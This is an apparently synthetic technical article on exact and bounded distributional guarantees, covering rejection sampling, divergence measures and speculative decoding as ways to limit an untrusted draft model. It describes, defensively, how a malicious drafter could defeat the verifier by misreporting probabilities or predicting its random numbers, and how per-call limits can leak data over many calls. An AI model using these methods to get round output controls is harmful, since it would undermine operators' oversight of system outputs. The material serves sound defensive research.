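# Exact distributional guarantees as limits on what an untrusted model component can change

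## Output distributions, rejection sampling and three measures of difference

A distributional guarantee is a proof that a partly random system produces each possible output with the same probability as a reference system, or with probabilities that differ from the reference by no more than a stated amount. These proofs are useful in AI when a system contains a part that its operator does not want to trust, such as a small model that drafts text to save computing time, a rented machine that generates text, or a model that learned from data nobody checked. The operator cannot foresee everything the part might do, but can put a sampling rule between it and the final output, and choose the rule so that the output probabilities still meet the guarantee.

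The trusted reference, p, is the distribution the operator would be content with. The untrusted component proposes outputs from a distribution q, and the system emits outputs from a distribution m, which depends on p, q and the rule. An exact guarantee is a proof that m equals p for every q the rule allows. A bounded guarantee is weaker because it lets m differ from p, within a stated limit on some measure of difference. How much weaker depends heavily on which measure the limit uses.

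### From tokens to whole answers

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands of words and pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes text generation in terms of probability theory. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the sampler draws a special token that ends the answer.

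The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If an answer consists of two tokens and the end symbol, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. Drawing token by token therefore gives an exact draw from the distribution over whole answers. It follows that a rule that produces the correct next-token distribution after every possible beginning also produces the correct distribution over whole answers.

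The output distribution depends on the sampling settings. Temperature divides the token scores by a constant before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 changes token probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Two systems with identical weights and different settings have different output distributions, so "the reference" has to mean the weights, prompt and settings together.

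The probability of one given answer is easy to compute. But comparing two models exactly over all answers requires summing over every possible string, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out. This is one reason to want a rule with a proven guarantee instead of relying only on measurements made afterward.

### Rejection sampling

The oldest rule of this kind is rejection sampling, which Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace to John von Neumann in 1951. It turns draws from q into draws from p. It needs a number M at least as large as the ratio p(x)/q(x) for every output x, and it runs as follows:

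1. Draw x from q.
2. Accept x with probability p(x)/(M q(x)). The choice of M keeps this number at or below 1.
3. If x fails, discard it and go back to the first step.

In any one round, the probability of proposing x and then accepting it is q(x) · p(x)/(M q(x)), which equals p(x)/M because q(x) cancels. Summing over all x gives the probability that a round ends in acceptance, 1/M. Dividing p(x)/M by 1/M gives the probability that an accepted output is x, which is p(x), so accepted outputs follow p exactly. Since each round succeeds with probability 1/M independently of the others, the sampler needs M proposals on average.

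If there are three possible outputs, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the largest ratio is 0.5/0.2, so M = 2.5.

| Output | p | q | p/q | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to 0.4, which is 1/2.5, and its entries are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, the same as in p. The sampler keeps every A, because q proposes A too rarely, and rejects most of the Cs.

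*On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (Goc and Flamich, 2024) proves that any sampler whose decision to stop depends only on the draws so far needs at least M draws on average. Suppose the sampler uses K draws on average. The expected number of those draws that fall in a set A is q(A) times K. The sampler cannot output something from A more often than A turns up, so p(A) is at most q(A) times K. In the example, half the outputs must be A but only a fifth of the proposals are, so the sampler needs at least 2.5 proposals per output on average.

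Rejection sampling takes too many proposals to be practical for long texts if each proposal is a whole answer. The ratios multiply across positions, so with the example's p and q at each of 20 positions, M is 2.5^20, or about 91 million. The same sampler needs about 50 proposals in total if it works token by token.

An operator may prefer to abstain, returning nothing after n failed rounds. Block and Polyanskiy bound the probability of this by e^(−n/M), which is less than 2% for M = 2.5 and ten rounds. Abstention does not weaken the guarantee in the direction that matters for safety, because the returned outputs still follow p and each appears at most as often as it would under p. The problem is worse when the proposal distribution q leaves the ratio p/q unbounded. Block and Polyanskiy show that exact sampling from a fixed number of draws is then impossible in general, so the operator can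 only approximate p.

Exactness also requires two conditions that an untrusted component could violate. First, M must be an upper bound. With M = 2 in the example, the acceptance probability for A would have to be 1.25, and capping it at 1 changes the output distribution to about (0.44, 0.33, 0.22). Second, the q(x) in the formula must be the probability with which the component actually draws x. If the component reports q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) but always proposes A, the sampler accepts A with probability 1 and the system outputs only A. The guarantee "for every q" therefore applies only when the rule uses the correct probabilities for q.

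The accept-or-reject step must also be sound. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models perform this step. They asked models to simulate 100 flips of each of 101 coins with different biases, either directly or by accepting or rejecting proposed flips, as in rejection sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gaps between true and observed frequencies, summed over all the coins, averaged 19.8 across four phrasings of the direct prompt and 6.1 with rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would total about 3 by chance. Rejection sampling removed most of the bias but gave no exact guarantee, because the model's acceptance decisions were themselves biased.

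### Three measures and what each implies for a bad event

When m does not equal p, the operator usually cares about a particular bad event E, such as an answer that contains working exploit code or a customer's address. An event bound turns a limit on the difference between m and p into an upper limit on m(E), the probability that the system produces E.

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For discrete outputs, it equals half the sum of |m(x) − p(x)|, which is also one minus the probability mass that the two distributions share. In the example, p and q are 0.3 apart. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves that the acceptance rule of speculative decoding, which replaces a rejected proposal instead of starting again, keeps proposals at a rate of one minus this distance, or 70% here. The event bound follows directly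 from the definition, since m(E) ≤ p(E) + d whenever the distance between m and p is at most d.

**Maximum divergence** is the logarithm of the largest ratio m(x)/p(x) over all outputs x, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If it is at most k bits, then m(x) ≤ 2^k p(x) for every output, and summing over the outputs in E gives m(E) ≤ 2^k p(E). *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) derives the bound this way and bases a definition of copyright protection on it.

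**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of that same log ratio over draws from m. In symbols, KL(m‖p) is the sum over x of m(x) log(m(x)/p(x)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. An average gives less away about any single event, so the event bound takes more work. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, obtain it in two steps. First they reduce everything to whether E happened. Coarsening the outcomes in this way can only shrink a KL divergence, so with a = m(E) and b = p(E),

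a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ K,

where K is the limit in nats. Then they simplify. The terms a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) are never below −ln 2, and the term with ln(1/(1 − b)) is never negative, so the left side is at least a ln(1/b) − ln 2. Rearranged, m(E) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p(E)).

Suppose now that the reference produces the bad event once in a million answers.

| Measure | Limit | Event bound | Highest m(E) when p(E) is one in a million |
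|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | p(E) + d | about 1% |
| Maximum divergence | 3 bits | 2^k p(E) | 8 in a million |
| KL divergence | 3 bits (2.08 nats) | (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p(E)) | 20%; about 18.5% from the unsimplified inequality |

A total variation distance of 0.01 is a strict limit for ordinary quality, but it can still let the probability of the one event the operator fears rise by a full percentage point. Vyas and colleagues make the same point about copying, noting that users may tolerate a model that is 1% worse, but a model that reproduces protected text 1% of the time is a legal problem.

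It is easy to build a distribution that reaches the KL figure, so the figure is not an artefact of a loose proof. Let m produce E 18.5% of the time and otherwise behave like p with E removed. The log ratio is about 17.5 bits on the draws in E and about −0.3 bits on the remaining 81.5%, which gives an average of 3 bits. A rare event can become 185,000 times likelier without exceeding the limit, because most draws contribute almost nothing to the average. If the event were a million times rarer under p, the simple bound would only fall from 20% to 10%, whereas the bound from maximum divergence would fall a millionfold. Vyas and colleagues recover something close to the stronger bound for KL divergence, on the extra condition that the log ratio almost always lies near its average, but this example does not meet that condition.

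Very small KL limits do give real protection, but only the unsimplified inequality shows this. The simple formula cannot give a bound below 5% in this example, even at K = 0, because of the ln 2 term. Keeping the probability of the one-in-a-million event to one in a thousand requires a limit of about 0.006 nats.

A limit on one measure can imply a limit on another. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) treats KL divergence and maximum divergence as members of one family, Rényi divergence, at orders 1 and infinity. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a limit of k bits on maximum divergence is also a limit of k bits on KL divergence. The converse is false, as the 18.5% example shows. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. A KL divergence of 0.0002 nats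 therefore limits the distance to 0.01, but at 3 bits the bound is slightly more than 1, which excludes nothing because the distance never exceeds 1.

Maximum divergence also has a weakness, which is that it constrains common behaviour only loosely. A limit of 3 bits lets the system always do something that the reference does one time in eight. If p declines to answer an eighth of requests, m could decline all of them. The limit does keep rare outputs rare, so it suits an operator who fears a rare disaster better than one who needs the system to stay useful.

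### Why the order of the arguments matters

Total variation distance is symmetric, but KL divergence and maximum divergence depend on the order of the two distributions, and one order can give a small value while the other gives an infinite one. Suppose m samples from p half the time and otherwise returns a forbidden output that p never produces. KL(p‖m), the average log ratio of p to m over draws from p, is 1 bit. KL(m‖p), the average log ratio of m to p over draws from m, is infinite because half of those draws are the forbidden output, which has zero probability under p.

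In the reverse case, m follows p but drops a set of outputs that make up half of p's probability. Now KL(m‖p) is 1 bit and KL(p‖m) is infinite. A limit on added bad behaviour therefore has to use KL(m‖p), which averages over what the system emits and has p in the denominator. A small KL(p‖m) is evidence that the system still covers what the reference does, but it barely limits what else the system does. The two orders give the same value for the p and q of the earlier table only because one distribution is the other reversed.

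Mismatched sampling settings can make a divergence infinite by accident. If the reference uses top-p sampling and the actual system does not, the system sometimes emits tokens that have probability zero under the reference. Both KL(m‖p) and the maximum divergence of m from p are then infinite, even though the system and the reference use the same weights.

### How limits add up

Sampling rules mostly act on one token at a time, but the bad event concerns a whole answer or series of answers, so the small differences allowed at each token add up.

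Per-token limits on maximum divergence add up over an answer because the probability ratio for the answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so their logarithms add. A limit of 0.01 bits per token allows 5 bits over 500 tokens, which is a factor of 32, so the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 32 in a million. At 0.1 bits per token, the total is 50 bits, a factor of about 10^15, and the bound no longer restricts the probability of that event.

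KL divergence obeys a similar chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives by writing the log ratio of two answers as a sum over tokens. The divergence for the whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, averaged over beginnings that the first distribution generates. Total variation distance satisfies an inequality instead. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves it by changing one distribution into the other in n steps, replacing the rule for a single token at each step. Each step moves the distribution over answers by at most the largest distance at that token, so n tokens at distance d give a total distance of at most n times d. With d = 0.01, the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, after a hundred tokens.

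*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of accumulation in models that compress their key-value cache, the stored intermediate results from the text so far. Under one fourfold compression, the KL divergence from the full model to the compressed one was about 0.023 nats per token. At that level the compressed model typically gives a token about 98% of its original probability, a difference few users would notice. After 250 tokens the total was about 6 nats, so an answer typical of the full model had become some 400 times less likely. On a tool-calling test with the same compression method, a word-overlap score stayed above 75% of its uncompressed level, while the share of fully correct calls fell below 10% of its uncompressed level. This divergence is KL(p‖m), so it measures the loss of the reference's behaviour and puts no upper limit on the probability of new bad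 events.

If the danger is a single bad answer, its probabilities add over repeated calls. At 8 in a million per call, the chance of at least one bad answer in 10,000 calls is at most 8%, compared with 1% for the reference. If the danger lies in the answers taken together, the divergences add instead. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for independent draws, so a hundred independent calls at 3 bits each amount to 300 bits.

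Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, turned this into an attack on per-call limits. For any k above zero, he constructed models that stay within k bits of a reference that only flips fair coins, yet let a user recover the entire training set with probability above 99%. Each answer may leak up to k bits, and the leaks add up over repeated calls. For example, if the reference is one fair coin and k = 0.01, the limit permits a coin that lands on a chosen side 50.35% of the time. The choice of side can encode one secret bit, which a user can infer with 99% confidence from roughly 110,000 flips. The number of calls in Cohen's theorem grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the data and in 1/k.

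Under an exact guarantee, m equals p at every token, after every possible beginning and on every call, so each divergence is zero and so is their sum. A million calls to the system then have the same joint distribution as a million calls to the reference, even if the user chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. A guarantee that only bounds the divergence needs an enforced limit on answer length and number of calls.

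### Every guarantee is relative to the reference

All these results compare m with the reference p, and they assume that p is acceptable. The system may share any of p's faults. If p gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers to some prompt, then under an exact guarantee m also does so in 1% of answers. Under a limit of 3 bits on maximum divergence, m may do so in up to 8%.

A high probability under p also does not make an output good. Aboulalaâ stresses that a language model's probabilities measure how typical a text is, and that the training objective has no term for whether a statement is true. An exact sampling rule preserves hidden flaws in the reference, such as a trigger phrase that someone planted in its training data.

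The comparison also holds for each prompt separately, so the user has some control over the baseline. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. A reference that never saw the text in training will print it too, so p(E) is close to 1 and no event bound meaningfully limits the model's probability of printing it. They regard this as the right result because the copying comes from the user. An operator who wants to keep the text out of the output, whoever supplied it, would need a reference that refuses the request.

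## Speculative decoding with an untrusted draft model

Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, the large target model scores them all at once, and an acceptance rule decides which to keep. The rule makes the final text follow the target model's distribution exactly. Here the target model's distribution is the trusted reference p, and the draft model is the untrusted component with distribution q.

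The method saves time because a large model spends most of each generation step moving its weights through memory rather than doing arithmetic, so scoring several tokens in one pass takes about as long as generating one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives an example in which the system wrote a 38-token sentence with nine runs of the target model.

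Speculative decoding borrows an idea from processors, which often start a task before it is clear whether the result will be needed. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) applied the idea to sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another. Leviathan and colleagues at Google then found a rule that preserves the target model's output distribution under random sampling. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind independently found the same rule. Their paper, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), used a 4-billion-parameter draft model to make the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times faster. Both teams wanted speed, and they proved the rule exact for every draft model so that engineers could choose one freely, but the same proof also limits what a malicious draft model can do.

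### The acceptance rule

One round with K drafted tokens runs as follows:

1. The draft model generates K tokens, drawing each from q given the text so far and its own earlier guesses.
2. The target model reads the text and all K guesses in one pass. This gives p at K + 1 positions: after the existing text, after the first guess, and so on.
3. The verifier, a piece of code under the operator's control, goes through the guesses from left to right. It accepts a guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), using a fresh random number each time.
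4. At the first rejection, the verifier draws a replacement from the residual distribution. To form it, the verifier subtracts q from p for every token, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It discards all later guesses, because they continue a text that no longer exists.
5. If it accepts all K guesses, the verifier draws one extra token from p at the last position.

Each round therefore adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens.

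With the previous section's example, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), one position works out like this:

| Token | p | q | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The verifier keeps 70% of the guesses, compared with 40% for ordinary rejection sampling. It rejects only Cs and replaces each rejected C with an A, the only token that q proposes too rarely.

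### Why the output follows p for every q

The proof by Leviathan and colleagues adds the probabilities of the two ways a token x can reach the output. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the verifier accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Summing this over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, which is the overlap of p and q.

The rejection rate is 1 minus that overlap, which is the total variation distance d. Since the probabilities in p add up to 1, d also equals the sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x)), the number that rescales the residual distribution. The probability of a rejection followed by the replacement x is therefore

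d · max(0, p(x) − q(x))/d = max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Adding the two routes gives min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which is p(x) whether q(x) is larger or smaller.

The calculation does not depend on the quality or purpose of q. Suppose a tampered draft model always proposes C, so q(C) = 1. The verifier accepts C with probability 0.2 and otherwise draws A or B in the ratio 5 : 3, so the output distribution is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Similarly, a draft model with a planted trigger phrase can propose malicious code whenever the phrase appears, but the output will contain that code with the same probability as if the target model had generated the text alone.

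Exactness at every token makes whole answers exact too. In *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that the expected number of rejections in an answer is the sum, over positions, of the average distance between the draft and target models' next-token distributions. They also proved that no other exact rule that accepts or replaces one token at a time rejects less often.

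A rule that checks the drafted tokens together can accept slightly more of them on average. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a two-token vocabulary and a draft of length two, in which the standard rule accepts an average of 10/9 drafted tokens per round and the block rule accepts 11/9. The block rule is still exact, and it made generation 5% to 8% faster in tests with Google's PaLM 2 models.

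The replacement step matters as much as the acceptance step. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common shortcut in which the system draws the replacement from p so that it need not keep all of q. In the example, this changes the output distribution to (0.35, 0.39, 0.26). A draft model that always proposes C can raise C's probability from 0.2 to 0.36, and a very rare token can become almost twice as likely. The maximum divergence is then nearly one bit per token, which is too loose a limit for long answers. Some systems also deliberately loosen the acceptance rule, which has larger effects.

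### False reports of q

Like ordinary rejection sampling, the rule is exact only if the proposed token is actually drawn from the reported q. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) states this condition and also requires the verifier's random numbers to be independent of the proposal. Chen and colleagues allow any drafting method "as long as it exposes logits", the scores from which the verifier can compute q, but exposing logits does not guarantee that the token was drawn from q.

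Suppose p(C) = 0.2, and a drafter (the draft model together with the machine that runs it) always sends C but reports q(C) = 0.2. The verifier accepts C with probability min(1, 0.2/0.2) = 1, so the output is C every time instead of 20% of the time.

The drafter does not need access to p. It can report a tiny probability for its chosen token, say one in a billion, and the verifier will accept the token if p makes it at least that likely. A token with a probability of one in a million under p is then certain to be accepted. With four guesses per round, the drafter chooses four of every five tokens, and the target model supplies only the fifth, which continues text the drafter wrote. The drafter can force any token except those with probability zero under p, such as tokens removed by top-p sampling.

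Requiring the drafter to report all of q, instead of only the drafted token's probability, does not solve the problem. The drafter can misreport that token's probability and spread the rest over other tokens. One draw cannot disprove the report, since a token with a reported probability of 0.2 will sometimes come up. Over many draws, the operator could compare token frequencies with the reported probabilities and catch a drafter that always misreports, but one that misreports only on a few chosen prompts would leave too little data for the test.

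If the operator downloads the draft model's weights and runs them with its own sampling code, that code computes q and draws the token from it, so the premise holds even if the weights are malicious. The danger arises when someone else's machine does the drafting, as in *AsymSpec* (2026), where the draft model runs on a user's device and the target model runs in the cloud. The cloud decides whether to accept a token using only the token and the probability that the device sends with it. The system is designed for slow networks, and its exactness depends on the device being honest.

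Even an honest device can break the premise that each token is drawn from the reported distribution. Sending a full distribution for every token takes a lot of bandwidth, so devices round the probabilities first. *Quantize-Sample-and-Verify* (2025) points out that in earlier schemes, the device drew the token from the original distribution and then rounded. In one example, the device draws from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) but reports (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and the output distribution becomes (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). The fix is to round first and draw from the rounded distribution, so that the device reports the distribution it used.

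### Accepting tokens without any reported probability

The verifier can also ignore the report and set q(x) = 1 in the acceptance rule, as if the drafter had been certain to send the proposed token x. It then accepts x with probability p(x) and otherwise draws from p with x removed and the other probabilities rescaled.

For each fixed x, the rule samples exactly from p. The verifier outputs x with probability p(x). To output any other token y, it must first reject x, with probability 1 − p(x), and then draw y, with probability p(y)/(1 − p(x)), which gives y a total probability of p(y). Since every proposal leads to the same output distribution, any mixture of proposals does too, so how the drafter chose x does not affect that distribution.

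In a simpler form of the same rule, the verifier draws its own token from p and always outputs it. If the draft token matches, the verifier moves on to the next one, and if not, it discards the rest of the draft. *ReAnchor* (2026) uses this form for a drafter that produces a whole block at once, and notes that it requires no proposal probabilities. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves exactness for a related case, in which the drafter offers several candidates at each position and the verifier accepts if its own draw is among them. The acceptance rate is then the total probability that p gives to the candidates. Deployed software already supports drafts without probabilities. In the documentation of the *rejection sampler* in vLLM, a program for serving language models, draft probabilities are optional because a drafter that looks up word sequences in a table has none.

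This repair removes the first condition, honest reporting, but its accept-or-reject form still requires the second, independence. Suppose the verifier accepts x when a random number r between 0 and 1 is below p(x), and the drafter can predict r. The drafter proposes C when r is below 0.2, and the verifier accepts. Otherwise the drafter proposes A. The verifier rejects A when r is 0.5 or more, which happens half the time, and then draws C with probability 0.4. The output distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the drafter has doubled the probability of C without reporting any numbers.

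Drawing a token from the target distribution p and comparing it with the draft is safer than the standard accept-or-reject test. Once the verifier has fixed the random numbers for a position, its token there is also fixed, and the drafter can affect only whether the draft matches. Both methods give the same distribution when the random numbers are secret, but only the comparison method can still guarantee it if they leak.

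The drawback is a lower acceptance rate. If the drafter honestly draws from q, its token matches a separate draw from p with probability equal to the sum of p(x)q(x), which is 0.29 in the example instead of 0.70. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) calls this naive verification and notes that it rejects tokens even when the drafter and the target are the same model. With p = q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), two separate draws agree only 38% of the time. The acceptance rate is not reduced if the target always picks its most likely token, because its choice is then not random.

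### Shared random numbers

Using the same random numbers for the drafter and the verifier recovers most of the lost speed. The usual method is the Gumbel-max trick. For every token i in the vocabulary, the verifier takes a random number u_i between 0 and 1, computes −ln(u_i)/p_i, and outputs the token with the smallest result.

Choosing the token with the smallest −ln(u_i)/p_i gives an exact draw from p. Here −ln(u_i) behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1, and dividing it by p_i gives the waiting time for an event with rate p_i. Among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so token i is chosen with probability p_i. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which adds Gumbel-distributed noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

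*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) has the drafter do the same calculation with the same u_i, but with q in place of p. A token with a small −ln(u_i) has an advantage under both distributions, so the drafter and verifier often choose the same token, but they can differ. With u = (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), the verifier's results are 1.02, 1.19 and 3.47, so it chooses A. The drafter's results are 2.55, 1.19 and 1.39, so it proposes B. The verifier still outputs A, as it would with any other drafter.

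Drafter invariance means that the generated text depends only on p and the random numbers, which is a stronger guarantee than an exact distribution. Under the standard rule, replacing the draft model leaves the probabilities unchanged but can still change the particular answer, even with the same random seed. The drafter draws every accepted token under this rule, which matters if somebody wants to hide signals in random choices. Daliri and colleagues wanted drafter invariance for reproducible results and easier debugging. They tested it with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 as the target and the 9- and 2-billion-parameter versions as drafters. The output was the same with both drafters, whereas standard speculative decoding gave different texts.

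Giving the random numbers to an untrusted drafter does no harm under this rule. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* proves that when the drafter offers a tree of possible continuations, the output stays the same no matter how the random numbers influence the tree. *On the SPOT* proves the corresponding result for diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in varying order.

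Each set of random numbers must belong to a fixed position in the output, as it does in both proofs. If the verifier drew a new batch every round and discarded the unused numbers, a drafter that knew the numbers could end a round early with a bad guess and so change which numbers decide the next token. The operator must also generate the numbers itself, with new ones for every answer, because a drafter that chose them could force any token with nonzero probability under p.

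A coupling is a joint way of drawing two tokens, one from p and one from q. The best coupling makes them equal with probability 1 − d, where d is again the total variation distance. The standard rule achieves this because the verifier has access to both distributions. Daliri and colleagues prove that two parties who don't know each other's distributions can use shared Gumbel noise to draw equal tokens with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d). In the example, this lower bound is 0.54 and their exact formula gives 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the best coupling.

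No method that relies on shared random numbers alone can improve on the lower bound for every pair of distributions. For example, take three distributions that are uniform on {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and draw a token from each with the same random numbers. No token belongs to all three sets, so at most one of the three pairs can agree on any draw, and at least one pair must agree no more than a third of the time. Every pair has distance 1/2, for which the lower bound is exactly 1/3 and the best coupling agrees with probability 1/2.

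With real language models, the rule of Daliri and colleagues seems to come closer to the best coupling than this worst case. *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) compares it with the standard rule, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 target and a 0.5-billion-parameter drafter. On grade-school mathematics problems, the standard rule produced 4.18 tokens per target pass and the rule of Daliri and colleagues produced 4.16. On a broader set of reasoning questions, they produced 3.43 and 3.32. Overall speed differed by at most about 2%, so an operator who does not trust the drafter can drop the assumption of honest reports with little loss of speed.

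### Several drafts at once

A system can raise its chance of a match by using several drafts. Rowan and colleagues give each of n drafts its own set of random numbers. For every token, the verifier takes the smallest of the n waiting times before dividing by p, which ties its choice to all the drafts. They also prove a lower bound on the chance that at least one draft matches. In the example, the bound is 0.63 with one draft, 0.75 with two and 0.91 with eight. In their tests with eight drafts, the rule produced 4.78 tokens per target pass on the mathematics problems and was about 5% faster than standard decoding with a single draft. It was about 13% faster on the reasoning questions.

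The extension weakens the invariance. Rowan and colleagues guarantee that, if the random numbers and draft texts are fixed, the output does not depend on which models wrote the drafts, though it may still depend on the texts. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) also defines this property, along with a variant that fixes the number of tokens produced in the round instead of the draft texts.

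The difference matters if a drafter is malicious. The verifier tracks which drafts still match the output and uses those drafts' random numbers to choose the next token. A drafter that knew the numbers for later positions could make one draft diverge early to change which numbers the verifier uses. It is safer to draw a single sequence from p and compare every draft with it, as in the tree scheme above, because extra drafts then affect only how many tokens each round produces.

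### What a bad drafter can still cost

Under an exact acceptance rule, the drafter cannot change the probability of any answer, apart from small numerical errors, but it can still affect how fast the answer is generated. A remote drafter must also read the conversation to continue it, and a guarantee about output probabilities does not keep that text confidential.

If the verifier accepts each guess with the same probability α, independently of the others, a round yields one token for certain, a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per target pass is therefore

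1 + α + α² + … + α^K = (1 − α^(K+1))/(1 − α).

With four guesses per round, the formula gives 2.8 at an acceptance rate of 0.7 and 1.1 at a rate of 0.1. The table applies the formula to the rules above, assuming that p and q match the example at every position and that the drafter follows its instructions.

| Rule | Acceptance rate | Tokens per target pass | Needed for an exact guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
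| Standard rule | 0.70 | 2.8 | True reports of q, and random numbers the drafter cannot predict |
| Comparison with a separate draw from p | 0.29 | 1.4 | Random numbers that are secret or tied to positions |
| Comparison using shared Gumbel noise | 0.63 | 2.4 | Random numbers that the operator generates and ties to positions |

A slow draft model limits the speed-up even when its acceptance rate is high. Leviathan and colleagues tested drafters of several sizes with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, translating English into German. A drafter with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.62 and made generation 2.6 times faster. One with 800 million parameters had a rate of 0.71 but made generation only 1.4 times faster. Even a table of word pairs, which takes almost no computation to consult, had a rate of 0.2 and made generation 1.25 times faster.

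Every round produces at least one token, so the target model never needs more passes than it would without a drafter. A bad drafter also cannot make answers longer on average, because the distribution over whole answers is unchanged. It can still add waiting time. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a target pass, four useless guesses per round slow the system to about 83% of its ordinary speed. A remote drafter could also stop replying, so the operator needs a time limit after which the target model continues alone.

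The waste in computation is larger. The target model evaluates five positions per round, no matter how many guesses it accepts. Under Leviathan and colleagues' formula, the target does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decoding when the acceptance rate is 0.7, and 4.5 times as much when it is 0.1, not counting the drafter's own work. The extra arithmetic may have little effect on a machine with idle processors, but on a busy server it takes capacity from other users.

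Acceptance can collapse even when nobody has tampered with the draft model. In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that adding a short piece of text to a prompt can make the two models disagree much more often. On grade-school mathematics problems, the average time per answer rose by 62%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, and the number of tokens per round fell from 6.03 to 3.68. Accuracy changed little, from 82.1% to 80.2%. Block verification did not help, with a slowdown of 65%. Earlier the same year, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect with other models in *Mistletoe*, where the average speed-up over ordinary decoding fell by about half on each of three benchmarks.

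The exact guarantee still holds under these attacks, but the added text changes the prompt and therefore p, so the answers can get worse. When Wang and colleagues reused their text on programming problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 82.9% to 68.3%.

Because a drafter affects only speed, the operator can detect a bad one by its acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues show how to do this for a pool of drafters. Their system runs each drafter on text the target model has already verified and computes how often the verifier would have accepted its guesses, with no extra calls to the target. It can then switch to the best drafter mid-answer. Switching leaves the output distribution unchanged if the choice depends only on past text and not on random numbers the verifier has yet to use.

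## Relaxed acceptance rules and what they do to refusals

The exact acceptance rule rejects many drafted tokens that would have done no harm. A relaxed rule, also called lossy verification, accepts some of them. Each pass of the target model then yields more tokens, but m no longer equals p.

*Fuzzy Speculative Decoding for a Tunable Accuracy-Runtime Tradeoff* (Holsman, Huang and Dhingra, 2025) argues that matching the target model's distribution exactly is often unnecessary. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target and the 8B version as the drafter, exact decoding solved 95.1% of grade-school math problems at 16.8 tokens per second. A mildly relaxed rule solved 95.2% at 19.5 tokens per second, and a looser rule solved 93.1% at 22.0. *Cactus* (Hao and Mou, 2026) adds that operators already alter a model's distribution whenever they choose a temperature.

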